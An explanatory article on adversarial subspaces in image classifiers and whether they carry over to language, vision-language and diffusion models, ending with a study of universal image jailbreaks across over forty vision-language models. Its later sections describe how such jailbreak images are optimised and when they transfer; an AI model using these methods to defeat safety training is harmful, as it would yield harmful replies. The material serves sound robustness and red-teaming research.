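# Do adversarial subspaces found in classifiers carry over to generative AI systems?

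## What adversarial subspaces are and what their transfer would mean

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, though a person would see no relevant change. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda made an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) label it a gibbon with high confidence. The phenomenon is older than modern neural networks. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had demonstrated it on simple spam filters by 2004.

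An adversarial subspace is the space spanned by several independent directions in which a small change to an input makes a model err. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated the number of such directions in classifiers and found that two separately trained digit classifiers shared about 25 of them. Researchers know much less about these subspaces in generative models, which produce text, images or sound instead of labels.

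### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier decides whether a picture shows a 3 or a 7. Its inputs are the brightnesses of the picture's 1,000 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the picture shows a 7. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and one picture of a 3 has a total of −2, so the classifier gives it a 12% probability of being a 7.

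If we now raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.035 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, each change adds only 0.0035 to the total, but a thousand of them add 3.5. This brings the total to 1.5 and the probability of "7" to 82%. If the signs of the shifts were random, most of them would cancel and the total would typically move by about 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalize the argument. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a largest shift of ε per input, the total can move by ε × m × n. The effect of a fixed shift per pixel therefore grows with the number of pixels. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, a shift of 0.0035 would be enough in the example above, which is less than the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image can record. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) illustrates the same jump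 from 12% to 82% with a much larger shift of 0.5 per pixel.

The effect is just as large on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. After they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, it misclassified 99%, although people can still read such digits easily.

It is doubtful that the same mechanism explains the errors of deep networks. A typical deep network is only piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding the exact boundaries between the pieces. In its experiments, images and their adversarial counterparts lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This weakens the linear explanation for deep networks, although the attack that Goodfellow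 and colleagues derived from that explanation still works on them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, still treat the cause of adversarial examples as an open question.

### Budgets, access and transfer

The perturbation budget is the largest change that a test allows an attack to make, measured by a stated norm (a rule for the size of a change). Under the maximum norm, which counts only the largest shift to any one pixel, the alteration above has size 0.035. Under the Euclidean norm, which is straight-line distance, it has size 1.1. A budget therefore means little without its norm. A robustness figure also needs its budget, because a model's measured robustness can shift considerably with the change allowed, as Cox and Bunzel (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*.

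The attacker in the example had to know the weights to find the worst direction. This is white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. NIST counts attacks that rely on such queries as black-box, while Zhang and colleagues call them grey-box and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who learns nothing from the target.

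An attacker without white-box access to a model can still build an attack on another model, called the source model, and then try it on the intended one, called the target model. A source model that stands in for a target is a surrogate. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a target that was not used to build it. When attacks transfer reliably, keeping a model's weights secret gives little protection, because an attacker can use a freely available model nearly as well.

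Tramèr and colleagues measured transfer using only pictures that both models labelled correctly before the change and that the source model mislabelled after it. The transfer rate is the share of these altered pictures that the target model also mislabels. Without the first condition, the target's errors on ordinary pictures could be counted as transfer.

### From one direction to a region

A single adversarial example identifies one direction that changes the label, but the linear example has others. Suppose we divide the 1,000 pixels into two halves and shift only the first half, by 0.05 per pixel. The total moves by 2.5, from −2 to 0.5, and the label changes. Shifting only the second half does the same. The two shifts have no pixels in common, so they are independent (geometrically, orthogonal), and any blend of them in proportions that add up to one also changes the label. With five groups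 of 200 pixels and a shift of 0.11 per pixel, there are five independent directions. The number of directions depends on the budget as well as the model, so the dimension of an adversarial subspace is not a fixed property of a network.

Researchers use the word "subspace" somewhat loosely here, to mean a connected region of misleading inputs that spreads out in many directions. A mathematical subspace extends both ways along every direction, but reversing the shifts in the example would only make the classifier more confident in the right label. An adversarial region is much harder to defend against than an isolated point, because a repair that blocks one direction leaves the rest open. It also gives an attacker more misleading inputs to choose from when trying to fool a second model.

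The second model has a region of its own, and attacks transfer where the two regions overlap. Tramèr and colleagues argue that regions of higher dimension are more likely to intersect. In three dimensions, for example, two lines through the same point almost never coincide, but two planes through the same point always share at least a line. More generally, two subspaces with random orientations are likely to share a direction only if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) gives this rule and extends it to cones.

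A picture in the standard set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, and so 784 dimensions. By this rule, two randomly oriented 25-dimensional subspaces should share no directions, because their dimensions add up to only 50. Real adversarial regions are neither flat nor random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that high dimension alone cannot explain the overlap in classifiers and that the two models must have learned something similar.

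Researchers have not settled what that something is. Zhang and colleagues collect explanations that include similar features, similar weights and similar decision boundaries (the surfaces in input space where a classifier's label changes). They also cite evidence that different models trained on a large photograph collection do not have similar weights. Cox and Bunzel offer a conceptual picture in which regions overlap more when models are more alike, but they think mapping the actual regions is likely infeasible. If overlap does depend on resemblance, the regions of two chatbots trained on much the same web text should overlap more than those of a chatbot and a digit classifier.

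### What changes when the model generates

A language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It usually has an encoder, which turns the image into vectors, and a projector, which converts those vectors into a form the language model can use. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt.

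| Model | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One image, file or sentence | One label from a fixed list | The wrong label |
| Language model | Text of any length | Text of any length | A false or harmful reply |
| Vision-language model | Images and text | Text | A description of something absent from the image, or a harmful reply |
| Diffusion image generator | A text prompt, sometimes an image as well | An image | A picture that does not fit the prompt, or that the developer meant to rule out |

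*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference between classifiers and language models. It measures the weakness of a model f at an input x by the largest distance between f(x) and f(x′) over all altered inputs x′ that the budget allows. For a classifier, the distance is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes. For a language model, f(x) is a probability distribution over all possible replies, and nobody has a good way to measure the distance between two such distributions. Replies can mean the same thing without sharing a word, and changing one word can reverse a reply's meaning.

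Most studies of jailbreaks (inputs that make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse) use a second language model to judge the replies. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge scores as producing the outcome the attacker wanted. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list several problems with this method. Many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a useless one, and attackers can fool the judge. A defence that filters replies in the same way as the judge scores them can also get a near-perfect result while missing whatever the judge misses. Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which such judges were often only slightly better than random guessing. A transfer rate between two language models therefore depends on the judge's verdicts, whereas one between classifiers is a plain count, so results from studies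 with different judges may not be comparable.

The limits on the input have also changed. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an attack on a classifier, so researchers limit how much an attack can change an image to ensure that the correct answer stays the same. A jailbreak doesn't need this limit, because the developer wants no harmful reply to any input. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers therefore almost always leave text attacks unbounded. Without a limit, an adversarial example no longer has to be a small change to an input, so there is no defined neighbourhood around the input in which to count adversarial directions.

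Even a researcher who wanted to limit how much an attack may change a text would have trouble setting that limit. A pixel's brightness can change by 0.035 or by a tenth of that, but text is discrete, so there is no word a thirtieth of the way from "cat" to "dog", and a small step in a direction has no direct meaning. Counting edits does not help much, because inserting one "not" reverses a medical instruction, while a complete rewording may leave its meaning intact. NIST cites an attack that drew a forbidden term as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot had refused the prompt with the plain word but answered the one with the drawing, although both meant the same thing. A language model does turn each token into a vector of continuous numbers, which can be changed in small steps, but the resulting vector generally corresponds to no text that a user could type.

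Vision-language models take continuous image input, as image classifiers do, so perturbation budgets and directions keep their usual meaning. Their output, however, is text and has all the scoring problems of other generated text.

Discrete text also makes failed attacks harder to interpret. A white-box search for adversarial examples almost always succeeds against an undefended image classifier, so a failure usually points to a mistake in the test. Schwinn and colleagues reported in 2025 that automated searches against language models still did worse than human attackers and often failed even on undefended models. A failed search may therefore mean that the model has no adversarial region or that the search was too weak to find it.

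### Three separate questions

To ask whether the classifier findings carry over to generative models is to ask three things:

1. Do generative models have adversarial regions of many dimensions?
2. Do two generative models share such regions?
3. Does classifier-to-generator transfer occur, meaning that an input built against a classifier or image encoder also misleads a model that produces text, images or sound?

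The claim that the 2017 result applies to every AI system is true only if the answer to all of these questions is yes, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one question for evidence on another.

Two models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without attacks transferring between them. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model (one that can also use products of pixel values) to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them at a rate above 60%. The researchers then marked two central pixels in every picture, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model cannot use this mark because neither pixel alone indicates the digit, but the quadratic model can because the product of the two values always does. After training on the marked pictures, both models were still easy to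 fool, the linear one by the usual attack and the quadratic one by a change of sign in the central pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both at once. The dataset is artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset behaves like it.

Transfer also does not show how large a region is. A jailbreak that works on ten language models shows that they have one misleading input in common, but they might share a large region around it or nothing else. Even a high attack success rate cannot distinguish between these two cases.

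Whether adversarial subspaces transfer from classifiers to generators is an even more separate question. Many vision-language models contain an image encoder that anyone can download. An image built against that encoder may mislead the whole system because the encoder is part of it, but this would not show whether the language model behind the encoder, or a second system with a different encoder, is vulnerable. A study also has to define success beforehand, because a classifier gives a label and a vision-language model gives a description. If a classifier takes the altered panda for a gibbon, a vision-language model might describe a gibbon, some other animal, or a panda with a wrong detail, and the study has to specify which of these counts. If the model describes the panda correctly, the attack has failed to transfer, but two vision-language models could still share adversarial regions that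 no classifier has.

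## Shared adversarial subspaces measured in classifiers

By 2017 researchers knew that adversarial examples fill connected regions of at least two dimensions, but they did not know how many. Tramèr and colleagues made the first direct estimate. They searched for as many mutually orthogonal changes to an input as possible that each fooled one classifier, then tested every change on a second classifier.

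### Counting independent directions

Their most successful method is the Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace (GAAS). It uses the loss, a number that is high when a model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient g of the loss points in the direction of input change that raises the loss fastest, and its length ‖g‖ is the rate of increase in that direction. A small change r to the input raises the loss by about the inner product r · g, which is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them.

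Suppose the budget allows changes up to a Euclidean length of ε, and the loss has to rise by γ before the model gives a wrong label. A change of full length along the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖, which is the most that any allowed change can achieve. If this is more than γ, the attacker can turn some way from the gradient and still succeed. The share of the maximum that the attacker needs is

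α = γ / (ε‖g‖),

so a change of full length works if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least α.

The maximum number of such changes that can be at right angles to one another is 1/α² rounded down, or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. Suppose k of them point along the orthogonal unit vectors u₁ to uₖ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the inner products u₁ · g to uₖ · g add up to at most ‖g‖². Each square must be at least α²‖g‖², so k is at most 1/α². An attacker can reach the maximum by taking k orthogonal axes and rotating them together until the gradient lies on the diagonal between them. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and each axis is then 1/√k, which is at least α.

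With a budget of 5, a gradient of length 1 and a required rise of 1, α is 0.2 and there are 25 directions, each about 78 degrees away from the gradient. Halving the budget leaves 6 directions, and doubling it gives 100. (I.e. the count grows with the square of the budget. That these round numbers give the same 25 as the experiment below is a coincidence.)

Tramèr and colleagues print the formula for α upside down, as ε‖g‖/γ. In the example this would make α equal to 5, which is impossible because α is a cosine and cannot exceed 1. They repeat the slip in the next sentence, where they say the number of directions grows with γ and shrinks with ε. The lemma and its proof are correct. The researchers also tried several values of γ for each input and counted only changes that actually fooled the model, so the slip should not affect their results.

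If the loss were exactly linear, every allowed change with a large enough component along the gradient would be adversarial. These changes fill a cap of the ball around the input, and the cap extends into all of the input's dimensions. The number of orthogonal directions measures how wide the cap is. It equals the square of the ratio of the budget to the input's distance from the decision boundary, so inputs near the boundary have far more directions than those farther away.

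### What the experiments found

The main experiment used two fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Both were trained to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, the standard dataset, and the source had fewer layers than the target. Perturbations were limited to a Euclidean length of 5. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, a perturbation of that length shifts each pixel by 0.18, which is visible but leaves the digits readable.

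Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions per picture that fooled the source model, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target model. The most vulnerable pictures had more than 200 directions on the source model. The researchers then sampled random points from the span of these directions, at the same distance of 5 from the original picture. These points fooled the source model in 99% of cases and the target model in 89%, so the space between the directions is adversarial too. The random points presumably combined the directions with positive weights, because reversing a direction would lower the loss.

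Two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, shared far fewer adversarial directions. On average, the source network had 15.18 directions, and only 2.24 of them transferred to the other network.

A third experiment used DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that a classifier labels as malware or harmless. The researchers described each app by 1,000 features that are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change them in small steps. They therefore divided the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and changed one group at a time, much like the groups of pixels in the previous section.

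| Models | Budget | Transfer rate of single attacks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random points in the span that fool source / target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Euclidean length 5 | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% / 89% |
| Convolutional, digits | Euclidean length 5 | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% / 63% |
| Fully connected, apps | 10 features | not given | 42 | 22 | not given |

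The app experiment is the closest of the three to text, because its inputs are discrete. It shows that a model with discrete inputs can have many independent weaknesses and share about half of them with another model. But the researchers did not verify that every altered app still behaved as before, and they chose the 1,000 features because those features had a large effect on the classification.

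The transfer rate of single attacks is a poor measure of the size of the shared region. The rate is 94% for the fully connected pair and 69% for the convolutional pair, but the fully connected pair shares eleven times as many directions. If a study reports only that two-thirds of attacks transfer, the shared region could have two dimensions or many more.

Random points fool the second convolutional network 63% of the time, but the individual directions do so only 15% of the time. Geometry offers an explanation if the points blend the directions in positive proportions. Such a blend always lies at least as close to the gradient as the directions it combines, so it is a stronger attack than most of them.

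The figure of 25 is thus an average for one pair of small networks at one budget, not a fixed value for all classifiers. It also depends on the search method. When the researchers searched only the area around each picture where the source network is exactly linear, they found 2.58 directions on the source instead of 44.28, and for 70% of the pictures none of these transferred. Every count is a lower bound because any search can miss directions.

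### How close the decision boundaries lie

If two models share an adversarial region, their decision boundaries should lie close together near ordinary inputs. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by moving in a straight line away from each test picture of a digit and recording where each model changed its label. They moved towards the nearest picture of another digit, towards an adversarial example and towards a random input. The models were a logistic regression (a linear classifier), a support vector machine (a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training examples) and a neural network.

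For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the picture to either of them. For instance, in the direction of the nearest picture of another digit, the logistic regression's label changed at a distance of about 4, and the other models' labels changed less than 1 away from that point. The gaps were small in random and ordinary directions as well as adversarial ones, so the models' class boundaries are largely in the same places. The exception was the support vector machine, because attacks built on it pointed in directions where the other models' boundaries were much further from its own. The researchers attributed this to how they had implemented the support vector machine.

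For a pair of neural networks, the source's boundary was an average distance of 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between it and the target's boundary was 0.32. A change of length 2 should therefore cross both boundaries in a typical case, well within the budget of 5. The researchers repeated the measurement with a target that had gone through adversarial training, in which the developer adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. The gap grew to 0.63, so crossing both boundaries took a change of about 2.3, still less than half the budget.

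So this defence had barely moved the boundary. It mainly spoiled the gradient that a white-box attacker follows, an effect called gradient masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the same effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A one-step attack made the defended model mislabel 26.6% of the pictures when it used that model's own gradient and 35.6% when it used the gradient of an undefended model of the same design, so the attacker did better without access to the target. Training on adversarial examples from several other models gave more protection against transferred attacks and also reduced the dimension of the adversarial region, so the number of dimensions depends on the training method as well.

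### A weakness that comes from the data

The data alone can explain part of the agreement between models. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average pictures of a 3 and a 7, then shifted every test picture by a Euclidean distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. Some pictures showed a faint trace of the other digit, but all stayed easy to read. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic classifier's from 99.3% to 51%, and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network did better, falling from 99.9% to 76%.

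The researchers also proved that such a shift must succeed under certain conditions. A linear or quadratic classifier can tell these 3s and 7s apart accurately only if it gives weight to the difference between the two averages, which makes it vulnerable to the shift. Any two accurate classifiers of these kinds therefore share at least this weakness. The convolutional network did not meet the proof's conditions. The result also depends on the data, since attacks did not transfer between the linear and quadratic models trained on the marked pictures described in the previous section.

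### How many dimensions an attacker needs

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed when they can change only a random selection of pixels or a random subspace of the input. Real attackers may face similar limits, for example if they control only one of a system's several sensors. The researchers tested convolutional networks of increasing size on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet, where each picture has 150,528 dimensions. The success rate fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about a tenth of the dimensions.

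An attacker who controls fewer dimensions can compensate with a larger perturbation budget. For an attacker who controls d of n dimensions with a budget of ε, success depends almost entirely on ε × d/n under the maximum norm and on ε × √(d/n) under the Euclidean norm. An attacker limited to a tenth of the pixels therefore needs ten times the shift per pixel, or about 3.2 times the Euclidean length, to do as well as one who controls them all.

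The linear classifier from the previous section, whose total has to rise by 2, behaves in exactly this way. An attacker who controls all 1,000 pixels can shift each by 0.02, while one who controls 100 has to shift each by 0.2. The Euclidean length of the perturbation grows from 0.63 to 2. Godfrey and colleagues derive a general rule of this form for other norms, though it breaks down for the norm that adds up the sizes of all the shifts. The rule closely fits deep networks, which they take as support for the view that adversarial examples result from locally linear behaviour.

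Combining this rule with the one behind GAAS shows that the two measurements are closely related. An attack in a random d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional input succeeds once ε × √(d/n) reaches the distance to the decision boundary, and the number of orthogonal adversarial directions, k, is (ε/distance)². The attacker therefore needs about n/k dimensions. For a digit with 784 pixels and 25 adversarial directions, this is about 31 dimensions, or 4% of the total. Both rules assume a linear model, so the result is only an estimate, but it explains how a random subspace can contain adversarial examples even when the number of orthogonal directions is small.

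Random subspaces are only a baseline, since an attacker who picks the subspace carefully can do better. The experiments also test one image classifier at a time, so they don't measure how much of an adversarial region two models share.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The shift between class averages works on many models because they all learned from the same data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general account of adversarial examples. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as how furry the animal in a picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input.

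A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label well on ordinary inputs, but a small change to the input can reverse its prediction. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns non-robust features as readily as robust ones.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog until a standard classifier labelled it a cat, then filed it under "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, so the animal a person would see was almost no help in predicting the label. The new classifier still achieved good accuracy on ordinary, unaltered pictures. It must have learned what a cat is from the slight alterations, which therefore contain real information about cats.

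They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features that a robust classifier used. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that was considerably more resistant to attack, even though it was not trained on any adversarial examples.

On this account, attacks transfer because any two models trained for the same task are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that this explains every case. They cite adversarial examples that another researcher built without using such features, and a new model trained on those examples cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), robust and non-robust features are entangled, so an alteration that looks like noise may still be related to something a person would recognise.

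### Features that share dimensions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that predicts which change will fool a given network, which the non-robust features account does not do. Here a feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction in its internal vectors. A layer with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 mutually orthogonal directions. If a network represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them in combinations that never occur naturally.

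The paper illustrates this effect with a network that stores the evidence for three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the vector (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1) and class 3 has (1, −1)/√2. The network multiplies each vector by the evidence for its class, adds the results, and scores each class by the inner product of this sum with the class's vector. Evidence for class 3 should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2. But the vector for class 3 points partly towards class 1 and away from class 2, so removing one unit of this evidence raises the score of class 2 relative to class 1 by 1.41. An attacker can therefore change the prediction from class 1 to class 2 partly by altering inputs that are unrelated to either class.

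If a second network stores class 3 as (1, 1)/√2, the same alteration moves the scores of classes 1 and 2 by equal amounts, so this part of the attack has no effect. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, but they have different weaknesses because they arrange the classes differently.

By the same calculation, for any class vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, the most efficient way to turn class 1 into class 2 is to change each input in proportion to the inner product of its vector with w₂ − w₁. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product the same, so two networks whose vectors differ only by a rotation have identical best attacks.

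Stevinson and colleagues tested the rule on an artificial task. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total, so the researchers could compute the right label after any change to the input. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. The directions of the attacks found by a standard search closely matched those the rule predicted, with a cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0 for random directions.

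This match is partly expected because the network is linear, so the predicted change is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and the search follows gradients. The experiments that varied the amount of overlap are better evidence that overlap causes the weakness. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network stored each class separately, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In a two-dimensional layer, raising the number of classes from two to eight reduced accuracy under attack from 98.7% to 11.1%.

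To study transfer, the researchers trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the evidence for each class varied independently, every network arranged its classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear together in pairs, the arrangements were somewhat more alike, and 33% transferred. When all the classes appeared together in one cyclical pattern, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotations, and 98% transferred. In this setting, the structure of the data led separately trained networks to share weaknesses.

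Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found a similar link in toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. But vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which suggests that their arrangement matters as well as the amount of overlap.

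### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with the same kind of network that most language models use. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final classification and varied its width. For each successful attack, they recorded how much it raised or lowered each class's score and compared these changes with the overlaps between the class vectors. They excluded the original class and the target class, since an attack changes those two scores by design.

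With 2 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the overlaps and the attack's effects was 0.89. For example, one attack that changed a classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

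A layer of 2 dimensions also reduced the classifier's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 89% to 59%. The effect does not require this drop, since a convolutional network with the same narrow layer kept an accuracy of 94.5% and still showed a correlation of 0.80. It does not require an artificially narrow layer either. Stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, made vision transformers use fewer of their available dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

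These correlations explain which classes an attack disturbs but not how vulnerable the classifier is. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the cause is not simply a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures improved as the layer widened. However, removing most of the overlap in this layer barely reduced the vulnerability. The rest may come from overlap in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

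Their evidence on transfer is also weaker here. The rise from 5% to 98% comes from the artificial task, and they report no transfer rates for vision transformers. Vision transformers trained from different starting points did have similar overlaps between classes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, this similarity vanished when training started from a model that had already learned from about 15 million photographs. That model made almost no errors on the ten classes, and each run spaced the classes evenly in a different, random order. If only the arrangement in this layer mattered, attacks should transfer poorly between such models. This prediction would be worth testing because large generative models also learn from huge datasets.

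Nobody can directly set or measure the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that tries to reconstruct a model's internal vectors from a small number of active features. On ImageNet classifiers, the reconstruction was more accurate for models with stronger adversarial training, as one would expect if those models had less superposition. Images altered by a many-step attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as unaltered images did. Both findings fit the mechanism, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the vulnerability it explains.

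### Brittle data or crowded storage

The two accounts differ on what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to the pattern in the data, which a small change to the input can reverse in any network. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how a network stores the feature, so the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another. The artificial task supports the second account, at least for small networks, because a network with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples while narrower ones had many.

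The experiment with apparently wrong labels is the best evidence for non-robust features, but Gorton and Lewis point out that superposition would produce the same result. If an attack works by activating many overlapping features, and those features are useful on ordinary pictures, a new classifier can learn something useful from the altered pictures. The two accounts are also compatible, and in both, attacks transfer because models learn from similar data. Neither gives a reason to expect every pair of models to share the same number of dimensions.

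Superposition is common in language models too. Meta's Llama 3 8B chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 128,000 using a vector with 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens have to overlap. Choosing the next token is formally a classification with one class per token, so the same interference could plausibly occur there. But Stevinson and colleagues ran their attacks on toy networks and image classifiers, whose inputs an attacker can change by tiny amounts, and they only conjecture that the mechanism matters in the largest models.

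## Image attacks that failed to transfer across forty vision-language models

Vision-language models are an obvious place to test whether the classifier results carry over to generative systems, because an attacker can change an image in tiny steps. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) is the largest early test of whether an image built to jailbreak one such model also jailbreaks others. It covered more than 40 models with downloadable weights and found almost no transfer. By 2024 researchers had already jailbroken individual vision-language models with altered images, and transfer had seemed likely because attacks transfer between image classifiers and some text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

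### One image for many requests

The researchers wanted a universal image, one that makes a model answer many different harmful requests. They collected such requests and paired each with an answer that would help the person asking. They then used a search to adjust the pixels of a single image until the model was likely to give those answers when given the image and the matching request.

The search minimised the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target answer. If the model gives each token of the answer a probability of 37%, the cross-entropy is about 1 per token. At 90% it is about 0.1. The search had no perturbation budget, so it could end at any colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Starting from random noise or from a photograph made no difference.

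An image might work only on the requests used to build it, so the researchers tested each image on other requests. They used 416 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, to build the images and another 104 to test them. They also generated requests on 51 topics, such as fraud and cybercrime, with 48,000 for building and 12,000 for testing.

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite that combines a few image encoders with a few language models in many ways. The researchers added 18 models of their own by pairing six language models with three encoder set-ups. They could therefore compare models that shared an encoder, a language model, both or neither.

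Cross-entropy penalises harmful answers that are worded differently from the target, so the researchers also had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking). They then rescaled the ratings to 0–100%. They tried two other judges but dropped them because their ratings often disagreed with the researchers' own. Because some models answer harmful requests without any attack, the researchers compared each attack's score with a baseline, the score for the unaltered starting image.

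### Every attacked model failed, and almost no others did

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its source model within 500 search steps, whether or not the language model inside had had safety training. None of the images transferred to models outside the "highly similar" groups described below. A target that shared the source's encoder or language model was no easier to jailbreak than one that shared neither.

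Attacks on classifiers often transfer better when the attacker builds them against several source models at once. The researchers tried this by building images against three different groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, on requests not used to build it, but no model outside the group. Jailbreaking eight models together took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

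This last result complicates the negative finding by showing that the models' adversarial regions overlap, since an image that jailbreaks eight models lies in the regions of all eight. But the attacker has no way to find an image in a ninth model's region without using that model.

An image of this size (512 × 512 pixels with three colours each) has 786,432 adjustable numbers. If each model imposed a single linear condition on them, eight conditions would leave 786,424 dimensions free, and an image chosen from these need not meet a ninth. Real models impose more than one condition each, and the conditions are not linear, but the example explains why the search could easily satisfy eight models and still fail on the next. By contrast, in the classifier experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, more than half the directions found on one fully connected network also fooled a second.

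### Transfer between near-copies

The researchers then looked for transfer where it should be easiest, among four models that had started with the same encoder, language model and random projector values. One was trained on a standard set of image conversations, and the other three on that set plus additional data. An image built to attack the first model raised the judge's score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself.

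In a second experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues attacked a model after one epoch (one pass through its training data) and tried the image on versions of the same model trained for up to three epochs. The attack transferred less well as training went on. The three-epoch version scored about 40%, against about 30% without an attack. They report elsewhere in the paper that scores can vary by 10 points in either direction just from the randomness of the replies, so this difference may not be real.

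In the third experiment, attacks did not transfer, even though the two models again had identical starting points. Developers can train the projector and the language model together (one-stage training), or train the projector alone first and then both together (two-stage training). An image built against a one-stage model did not work on its two-stage counterpart. The researchers point out that the extra stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point, which suggests that transfer depends on how image information enters the language model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) also attributes failed transfer to the projector, based on experiments on internal representations.

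Finally, the researchers chose one of the nine models from these experiments as the target and built an image against one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved with the number of source models. With eight, it came close to the highest possible score on every target except the two-stage model, which no image jailbroke.

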